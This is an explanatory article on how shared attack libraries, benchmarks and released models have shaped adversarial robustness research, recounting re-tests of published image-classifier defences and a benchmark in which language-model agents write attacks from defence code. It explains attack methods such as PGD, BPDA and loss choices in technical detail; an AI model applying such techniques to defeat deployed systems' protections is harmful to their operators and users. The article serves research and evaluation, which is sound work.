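# Open-source code and community projects in robustness testing, and their effect on research progress

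## What robustness testing is and what its researchers share

Robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model performs when its inputs change. An adversary may alter an image or text to make the model get it wrong, or the change may have an ordinary cause, such as fog, a shaky camera or a badly compressed file. The practice first became widespread with image classifiers, which label pictures. Most of the newer tools are for language models and agents, which are language models that can operate other software.

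Researchers in this field share much of what they build, including attack code, test data, trained models and the code for the defences they propose, often under licences that let anyone reuse it. This probably does some good, but it is harder to say how much and in what way, partly because a robustness score depends on both the model and the code used to test it.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary corruptions

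Most of this work began with a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's prediction error, and found that a change people could hardly perceive was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *secml*, which describes the attack library of that name, credit the main idea to work by Battista Biggio and others in 2012 and 2013. Biggio is on the secml team, so this is partly a claim of priority. Melis's group agrees, though, that the field boomed only after Szegedy's group found the weakness in the best image networks of the day.

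Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes matter. The simplest kind of model, a linear one, multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total then rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Each change has little effect, but a photograph contains a great many numbers, and all the changes raise the total. Random noise of the same size is far less effective because its effects mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. Using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, they changed the label that GoogLeNet,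 a prominent image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

Theorists are still working on the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda. A network labels the picture correctly until someone alters it too slightly for a person to notice.

Ordinary corruptions differ in that nobody picks them to hurt a particular model. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and averaged a model's errors over all 75 versions. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared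 with 43.5% for the older AlexNet, but corruption made its performance worse by about as much.

An average like this can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand random samples, but random samples can easily miss a worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an adversary searches for the failure deliberately. In theory, a tester could check every permitted change to an image. This usually takes too much computation, so testers run the best attacks they have and measure the share of test inputs that the model still gets right. This share, called robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because an attack that nobody tried might have succeeded on more inputs.

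### Threat models and gradient attacks

Robustness testing has to limit the attacker, since someone who may repaint the whole picture can beat any classifier. These limits make up the threat model, which covers what the attacker wants (any wrong label, or one in particular), what they know, and what they may change and by how much. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker does not, and may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. For images, the size limit is usually the maximum change to any single pixel, written ε.

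*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a re-examination of published defences, contains a good example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. (On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.) Other researchers can test a claim like this and refute it if it is false. Carlini and colleagues note that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to nineteenth-century cryptography. A defence that meets this standard should, in theory, be no weaker after its inventors publish the code.

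Most strong white-box attacks use gradients. When engineers train a network they compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and then use the gradient of the loss to work out how to adjust the network's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker runs the same machinery the other way round. They leave the parameters alone, take the gradient with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and his co-authors did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for repeating it in small steps, a procedure that goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD):

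$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image and y is its correct label. The image after t steps is xᵗ, and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. The function sgn discards the size of each entry and keeps only its sign, so that every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. Π is the projection: if a step has carried the image outside the allowed set, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. (The word "descent" is confusing, since the attacker is climbing, but going up on the loss is the same as going down on its negative.)

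### Why the score depends on the testing code

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. A weak attack fools it on 300 of those 900, which leaves 600 correct and a robust accuracy of 60%. A stronger attack fools the same model on 600 of the 900, which leaves 300 correct and a robust accuracy of 30%.

Real models show the same effect to a lesser degree. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It got 87.3% of the unaltered images right. With ε at 8 of the 255 brightness steps, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. A researcher who had stopped at FGSM could have reported, in good faith, a figure ten points higher than the one under twenty-step PGD. The settings of a single attack also affect the result. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits,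 the team's model scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps from one random starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 such points.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the model. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because the person running them has made a correctable mistake. Some defences also cause gradient masking, where they spoil the gradient an attack relies on but leave adversarial examples that a different method could find. In both cases the published robust accuracy is high, as it would be for a successful defence, so a reader who sees a figure of 60% cannot tell from it whether the model was strong or the attack was weak.

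### What researchers share

That ambiguity was the original reason for building attack libraries, software packages that implement many published attacks behind one interface. By 2019, three of them were established enough that Melis and colleagues chose them as the popular libraries to compare with their own.

The oldest is CleverHans, which Goodfellow and Papernot created in 2016 to benchmark how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples. Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) wrote in *Breaking things is easy* that machine learning "works, but may easily be broken". CleverHans is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow (2018) explained the comparison in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, saying that learning algorithms too often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

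*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (first posted in October 2016 and revised until June 2018) explains the library's purpose. When each group writes its own attack code, benchmarks are not comparable, because a good result may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. If everyone uses the same strong implementation, a weak attack can no longer explain a good result, and the reported scores become trustworthy.

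That is a sensible argument, but its promoters sometimes overstated it. In the 2018 talk, Goodfellow said that by benchmarking with CleverHans "you can be sure that your model is robust to the best known attacks". Eight months later, he and Papernot helped write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which warns that running existing attacks with their default settings is not sufficient, since their designers tuned them against older defences. Scores from a common implementation are comparable but can still be wrong, and a fault in the shared code affects everyone who uses it.

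Foolbox followed in July 2017 from the University of Tübingen. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single deep-learning framework, and that implementations of the same attack often differed in many details. Their package worked with six frameworks and offered more than 15 attacks. Foolbox searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, rather than fixing ε and counting errors. Its makers advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them found. They were unusually open about the fact that updates could shift the scores, and asked users to report the version number with every result and to compare two models only under versions that agree in their first two numbers.

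IBM launched the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, on 17 April 2018. According to The Next Web's *IBM's new AI toolbox puts your deep learning network to the test* (2018), the company described it as the first of its kind, although CleverHans and Foolbox already existed. In its own launch post, however, quoted in TechTarget's *IBM's new AI toolbox is designed to protect AI systems*, IBM mentioned similar efforts and said ART differed in its focus on defences and ways of combining them. IBM Research Ireland's announcement, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (2018), cited practical dangers such as glasses that defeat face recognition and stickers that make a traffic sign unreadable to a car. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) presented the library as a tool for developers who deploy models as well as for researchers. It covers neural networks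 and older kinds of model, such as decision trees, and includes defences against poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. IBM later gave the project to the Linux Foundation's AI body, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists some smaller projects: a text attack that swaps words for synonyms, a Matlab package for attacking support vector machines (an older type of classifier), and deep-pwning, which its makers compared to Metasploit, a toolkit that security professionals use to break into computer systems.

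Benchmarks and datasets give researchers the same test. Anyone can download ImageNet-C or regenerate it from code, and Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a common dataset would stop researchers from changing the standard for success or picking the corruptions on which their own method did best. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark works only if they don't.

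Sharing trained models matters because many groups cannot afford to train a large network themselves, and a retrained copy differs slightly from the one in the paper. Mądry's group released its complete code for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and invited the public to attack its networks.

Carlini and colleagues treat a defence's source code as the definitive reference for it, because authors can rarely specify every detail within the eight pages of a conference paper. Research groups did not always release this code. Of the defences that *Obfuscated Gradients* examined, four had complete source code available at the time.

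### Four routes from sharing to progress

The simplest way sharing could speed up research is reuse, where one group writes an attack and others run it instead of rewriting it. The secml library, for instance, takes in attacks from CleverHans, written for the TensorFlow framework, and runs them on models built in PyTorch, a rival framework. Good evidence of this benefit would be later work that demonstrably ran the shared code, together with some measure of the labour it saved. Download counts are weaker evidence because one person can download a package many times. Melis and colleagues cite download statistics for their claim that secml had more than 700 users within months of its release. According to a footnote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the team that analysed a batch of 2018 conference defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than evaluating their security.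 Taken at face value, this means five sixths of the work went into rebuilding code that already existed. However, this is one team's recollection, and released code also takes time to get running, so the saving would have been smaller than that.

The founders of CleverHans intended shared code to help research by making results comparable. If it does, two groups that test the same model with the shared tool should get the same number, and models should keep their ranking when the tool changes. If the ranking changes when testers replace one library's PGD with another's, then some of the apparent progress came from differences in software.

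Sharing may also help correct errors, because an outsider who has the code and the trained model can attack a defence directly, without first having to argue about whether they rebuilt it properly. Evidence for this would be published claims that were refuted when someone re-tested the released code or model, preferably with dates to show whether they were refuted sooner than claims published without code.

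Sharing might also make it easier to enter the field, because a newcomer with a library and a downloaded model can run a competent attack without having built either. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) comes from image forensics. The researchers used CleverHans to generate images that would mislead a system for identifying which model of camera took a photograph, and they justified using it with its developers' argument about comparable benchmarks. Stronger evidence than a single paper would be a growing share of useful results from people outside the founding laboratories, especially those with little computing power, and some sign that they could not have produced the work otherwise.

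Even if all this evidence were available, it would be hard to show that sharing caused the progress, because there is no otherwise identical field that kept its code closed to compare with. Over the same years, computers got faster, deep-learning frameworks improved and far more people took up machine learning. Any of these could explain a rise in output.

It helps somewhat to compare defences within the field, either those with public code against those without it, or results from before and after a library appeared. But research groups choose whether to release their code, and a group that trusts its defence may be more willing to do so. Testers also tend to choose defences whose code runs. If more errors are found in defences with public code, the reason may simply be that people looked for them there.

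It is unclear whether sharing should make published scores rise or fall. A correction usually lowers a score, so a field that shares well may appear to be going backwards for a while. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026), an independent researcher promoting his own testing tool, complains that new defences still come with optimistic claims that fail under stronger attacks. This could mean that a decade of open tools has taught researchers very little about testing their own work, but it could equally mean that the tools let other people catch their mistakes. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how many false claims would have survived if the code had stayed private.

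## Published defences re-tested from their released code

Re-tests of published defences are unusually easy to interpret. Each defence has a claimed accuracy under a stated threat model, and if someone else gets a clearly lower figure under the same threat model, the claim was too high, whatever the reason. Researchers have re-tested batches of defences this way several times since 2017, and they usually report where the code and models came from, so readers can see how much sharing them helped.

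### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. These were all the accepted defences except two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of the nine appeared strong because of the same fault. Under the threat model each paper had set, their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

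The fault lies in the gradient, which software computes by working backwards through the network one layer at a time, finding how much each layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, and multiplying these rates together. If one layer rounds its input, a slight change usually makes no difference to its output, so that layer's rate is zero and so is the whole product. PGD then has no direction in which to move the pixels and ends about where it started, so the tester counts the image as robust. Athalye's team called gradients "obfuscated" when a defence's design necessarily spoils them in this or a similar way.

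Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of zeros that fills with ones as brightness rises, like a thermometer. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because small changes in brightness usually leave the row unchanged, the gradient with respect to brightness is zero almost everywhere.

To expose the fault, the team used a substitute gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, rounding included, so that the network's answer is the true one. On the way back, the attacker swaps the rounding step for a smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, this meant replacing each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Other defences clean up the image before the network sees it, for example with JPEG compression, and return a picture very close to the original.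 Here the simplest substitute is to pretend that the cleaning step g does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker wants the gradient through the cleaning step and the network f together at the image x̂, and approximates it with the gradient of f alone, taken at the cleaned image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them, but over many steps the direction is good enough. The substitute has to be used only on the backward pass. When the team used it on the forward pass as well, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

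The thermometer encoding paper reported that its network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.031, under an attack designed for the encoding. With the substitute gradient, accuracy fell to 0%. The paper also reported 80% accuracy when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Athalye's team reproduced the 80% using the paper's attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker, presumably because it had trained against a weak attack. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had co-founded CleverHans two years earlier, so even researchers with good tools made this mistake.

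Gradients can also fail because a defence is random. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced the accuracy to zero. PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more likely under a generative model. This repetition amounts to an extremely deep network, in which gradients tend to vanish or explode. PixelDefend's inventors claimed 46% accuracy, but an attack using the substitute gradient reduced it to 9%.

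Readers could have spotted some of this without any code. The thermometer network had scored 80% against a white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. A white-box attacker knows more about the network and should never do worse, so the white-box attack had to be flawed. The paper lists other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterated one, or an attack that still fails on some images with no limit on how much it can change them.

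Complete code was public for only four of the nine defences, so the team reimplemented all nine and released the code. For PixelDefend they used a newer generative model than the original because a trained copy of the newer one was available. Three of the four defences with public code failed, as did four of the five without. One of the three was a detection method that its inventors had not meant as a defence. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, including the one by Mądry's group, which kept 47% accuracy. Keeping code private therefore did not protect weak defences that year, though rebuilding them took a great deal of work.

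### The recommendation to release code and models

Athalye's team concluded that nobody can test a claim of robustness unless its authors specify the defence completely, including every setting. They thought releasing source code and a trained model was perhaps the most useful way to do that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Athalye and Carlini wrote the next year with seven colleagues, recommended this to everyone who proposes a defence.

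The 2019 paper asks for both the code and the trained model, which should be the same model that produced the published figures. With a different model, a re-tester who gets a lower score cannot tell whether the cause is a wrong claim or the change of model. The paper also asks for a simple script that runs the whole defence on a given input. Inventors often don't write one because they care more about evaluating thousands of images quickly, but an outsider needs it first.

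This advice is worth following only if re-testers learn things from code and trained models that they could not learn from the paper. The next large re-test gives several examples.

### Thirteen defences, each with its own attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found that all of them scored substantially lower than their inventors had claimed. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported every result, so the tally is not a selection of their successes. The defences fell short even though more researchers were testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. According to the paper's figures, almost nobody did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone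 did by 2020.

Code for all thirteen defences was either public or available on request, compared with four out of nine in 2018, although the 2018 count was stricter because it covered only code that was already public. For each defence, the team read the paper and then the source code, guessed why the original attack had failed, and wrote a simpler attack aimed at the weak point.

Ensemble Diversity, a defence that combines several networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong answers, was reported to have 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues needed little new code to re-test it because they started from the inventors' evaluation code and trained weights. This also meant that a faulty reimplementation could not explain their lower results. Making the attack's steps three times larger reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps instead of 10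 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

One paper reported that its defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept 57% accuracy at an ε of 0.031 and nearly 40% at an ε of 0.5. The second figure is implausible, because an attacker who can shift every pixel by half the brightness scale can turn any picture a uniform grey. The paper had cited the fall in accuracy at large ε as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Researchers who re-tested the defence found an explanation in its code, which took a logarithm, passed the result to a function that exponentiates, and then took another logarithm. This sequence can destroy gradients through rounding errors. After the researchers removed the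 unnecessary steps, changed the loss function and made a few standard refinements, accuracy dropped below 5%.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss function and over 32% with another. The two normally differ by a few points, so the re-testers looked for a bug. The inventors had written their own version of PGD instead of using the one in CleverHans or Foolbox, and it used the raw gradient, whereas PGD usually uses only the gradient's sign. They told the re-testers that this was intentional, but their paper never defined PGD, so readers would have assumed the usual version. When a network is confident, the raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is undecided, so the attack barely changes the image. The defence itself used the same routine in its test for suspicious inputs. A new attack reduced the CIFAR-10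 classifier to 0% accuracy without ever triggering the detector.

A third paper described its own adaptive attack in two different ways, one in the main text and one in the appendix. The source code showed that the paper's evaluation used the main-text version, which averages the results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradient at each step works better, and lowered accuracy under attack from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

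For two defences, the released material was incomplete. The attack code for a speech-recognition defence had not been released. Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the attack contained an error, since it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, but they could not confirm what the error was. They wrote their own attack, which succeeded every time and needed only slightly more distortion than on an undefended system. The other defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. One version combined adversarial training with an especially slow reconstruction method. The team had no trained copy and never tested this version, because training one would have taken on the order of ten years of processor time. The claim for this version therefore cannot be checked without a great deal of computation, a situation the 2019 recommendation was meant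 to prevent.

Re-testers can make mistakes, but anyone with the model can check a successful attack by testing whether the model mislabels the altered images. Before publishing, the team offered to share their code or images with the inventors of all thirteen defences. Twelve groups replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The team then released the code for every attack.

They insisted that no tool could do this work automatically. Their argument, an informal theorem, is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A fixed set of attacks will therefore always miss some weak defences, so the tester has to look at how each defence works.

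### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) thought that evaluations went wrong largely because testers had to tune attacks by hand and often did it badly. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so testers don't have to tune them. They presented it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

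Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It also halves the step size if its best result has stopped improving. The search therefore starts wide and narrows around the most promising image.

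The two versions differ in their loss function. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, pᵢ is the probability derived from the scores, and y is the correct class. When the probability of the correct class is close to 1, all the others are close to 0. Every term is then nearly zero, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Large scores alone can cause this, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can make the attack fail without changing any predicted label.

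Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is the technical name for the raw scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here r is the highest score of any wrong class. The numerator is r minus the correct class's score, so it is negative while the network is still right. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

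The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change of a given size. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so a defence that works only by spoiling the gradient has no effect on it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. An image is robust if no permitted change can make the network mislabel it, so one successful attack is enough to show that it isn't robust, even if the other three fail. The results for four networks on CIFAR-10, with ε at about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, show how much the choice of attack can matter. All figures are percentages of test images that the network labelled correctly.

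| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |

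The level-sets network has the problem with large scores, and the cross-entropy attack barely lowers its accuracy. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and, by design, makes the gradient useless. FAB never succeeds against it, while random search is very effective. In every row, accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under the best single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

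Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 cases. In the remaining case, their result was 0.03 percentage points higher than the original, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. The median fall, calculated from the published figures, was about 4 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 13 cases, and by more than 30 in 8 of those. All nine tests on randomised defences also gave lower accuracy than reported.

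The large falls mattered because they changed the order of the models, whereas a uniform fall of 4 points would have left it the same. Bilateral adversarial training had a published score of 66.9%, almost 20 points better than Mądry's network, but was 17 points worse than that network when re-tested. Anyone using the published scores in 2019 to choose which idea to build on would have been badly misled.

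The study relied on sharing much more than the 2018 study did. Of the 49 models, 42 were public and the inventors sent 4 on request. Croce and Hein retrained the other 3 with released code and did not rebuild any defence from its written description. Access to shared models and code is probably how two people could cover so many. But they mention that several researchers did not reply, or could not supply a model or even code, and those defences are absent. The figures therefore cover only published defences whose inventors were willing and able to share. The others may have had worse results to hide, or may just have lost the files.

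Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own attacks on the four defences that both teams had tested. Their attacks completely broke two defences that AutoAttack broke only partly. On k-Winners-Take-All, for instance, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while their attack left 0.16% on a different network with the same defence. AutoAttack also does not apply directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. An automatic test corrects most of the exaggeration in reported robustness with little effort, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. However, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and someone who reads a defence's code may still break it after it passes.

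### Released code as a test for AI agents

The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can re-test a defence by reading its code and writing an attack. An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much it may change each one. It must return altered versions that the defence mislabels, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

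The team searched for defences in 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted in ten years on the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. A simple text classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reduced those to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The team then discarded papers without a link to code and checked the rest by hand, leaving 211 that were certainly defences, had code, and differed enough from one another to include. Most would not run after a few hours' work, usually because they needed obsolete versions of other software or lacked instructions. The team got defences from 46 papers working, a little over a fifth of the 211. Some of these papers had several defences or implementations, so there were 51 working implementations in total.

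Carlini and colleagues stress that code they could not get to run was not necessarily wrong. Still, their difficulty running code is a useful correction to the impression left by the re-tests of 2020, in which nearly everything seemed to be available. Those teams worked on recent defences and could write to the inventors. Someone who has only the repository years later will often find that the code no longer works.

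For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which Carlini and a colleague had rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. The best agent on these used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and defeated 18 of them (75%). The paper reports a 13% success rate for the same agent on the 51 real implementations, but gives the count as six in one place and nine in another. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet defeated 11 of the 51 real implementations (21%), but only 13 of the 24 course defences.

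Messy code may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different defences and the exercises may also be easier for other reasons. Where the agents got stuck is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to get each defence to take an image and return an answer in a standard form, and it managed this for 31 of the 51. It obtained a working gradient for 22, a successful one-step attack for 13 and a successful iterated attack for 11. So 20 of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it could test robustness. None of the models defeated any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version does not have.

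Giving the agent the paper as well as the code did not help, and sometimes made it do worse. The team suspects that the agent usually got stuck too early for the paper's description to help. The attacks were cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model. A successful attack on the benchmark does not definitively refute a defence, because the team sometimes simplified the defence or may have chosen poor settings for it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have become far more capable since, so these success rates are a poor guide to what a 2026 agent could do.

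### Would the errors have come to light anyway?

These studies leave little doubt that researchers found serious errors in published defences with the help of shared code and trained models. It is much harder to estimate how long the errors would have lasted if nobody had shared them.

Only the 2018 study covered a real mix of defences with and without public code, and there was no delay in re-testing those without it. Athalye's team decided to test the whole batch, rebuilt whatever they needed, and published all nine verdicts in the same paper. In 2020 every defence on Tramèr's list had code available, so no such comparison is possible, but the time to re-test still varied widely. Five of the thirteen were ICLR 2020 papers, and the re-test came out that February, about two months before the conference. Another had appeared at NeurIPS in December 2018, fourteen months before the re-test.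 Since all of them had code available, the difference must have had another cause, most likely when a capable attacker took an interest.

Capable attackers were also scarce. Carlini was an author of three of the four studies. Anyone could have downloaded the Ensemble Diversity code and increased the number of steps, but these papers show no sign that an outsider did so first. Another group had independently published a very similar attack on at least one of the thirteen defences, so the field did not depend entirely on one circle of researchers.

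The strongest case for sharing is that it allows more claims to be checked. A few determined experts can rebuild nine defences, and they would probably have tested the most prominent ones anyway. Two people would be very unlikely to rebuild 49 models from their written descriptions, and Croce and Hein did not try to rebuild even the handful whose inventors sent nothing. Without released models, many of the less famous claims in their study would probably have stood for years, while other researchers cited them and tried to improve on them. This is an inference from how the work was organised, since none of the four studies measured it.

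## Experiments comparing library implementations of the same attack

An attack library is useful only if its version of an attack works about as well as the original. Researchers who re-tested published defences usually changed the attack as well as the code, so their results couldn't settle whether it does. Answering that question requires running several versions of one attack against the same models, on the same images and with the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for 20 attacks. A 2019 dispute over the DEEPSEC platform had already shown how much damage a faulty version can do.

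### The DEEPSEC dispute

Xiang Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They rewrote many published attacks and defences to fit one interface, then compared them systematically. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) checked some of the results.

On MNIST, Ling's team reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, the one-step attack, with ε at 0.3. Carlini ran his own FGSM implementation on DEEPSEC's model and got 66%. He also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, and its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance can't explain the gap. If two attacks vary this much and each gets a single run, they have to differ by about 19 points before a reader can be reasonably confident that one is better,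 and Ling's team published no error bars.

JSMA, an attack that changes only a few influential pixels, succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% of the time when Carlini used the CleverHans version. DEEPSEC also reported 82.4% for PGD, compared with 100% in earlier work, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the models may have differed.

The platform's version of adversarial training had three faults. It trained on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones, it used a small network where the method needs a large one, and it stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini thought these faults might explain why Ling's team concluded that an older and weaker kind of adversarial training worked better than the kind Mądry's group had proposed.

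Some of his other objections concern the design of the experiments, which correct code would not have fixed. DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, so it never attacked the defences directly. It also compared success rates calculated on different sets of images. One attack appeared to beat its own stronger, iterated version by 39% to 16.3%, but the first figure came from only 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, and the second from all 1,000. The weaker attack had succeeded on about 52 images and the iterated version on 163.

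Carlini examined four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each. Five implementations are too few to estimate the error rate of the whole platform, especially if he began with the ones whose results looked odd. He had no objection to rewriting an attack from scratch, which he thought could be a valuable check, but he said the new version must then be compared with existing ones. CleverHans already had correct versions of everything he examined, in his view, and DEEPSEC's authors had not used them. (He was a co-author of the CleverHans technical report.)

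### How AttackBench compares attacks

Cinà and colleagues took their 20 attacks from six libraries, namely Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust, and added the inventors' own code where they could get it. This gave them 102 implementations. The count includes an attack more than once if it can work with several measures of how much an image has changed. There are four of these measures:

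- ℓ0 is the number of values in the image that the attack alters.
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the alterations.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one.
- ℓ∞ is the largest alteration to any single value, the usual meaning of ε for images.

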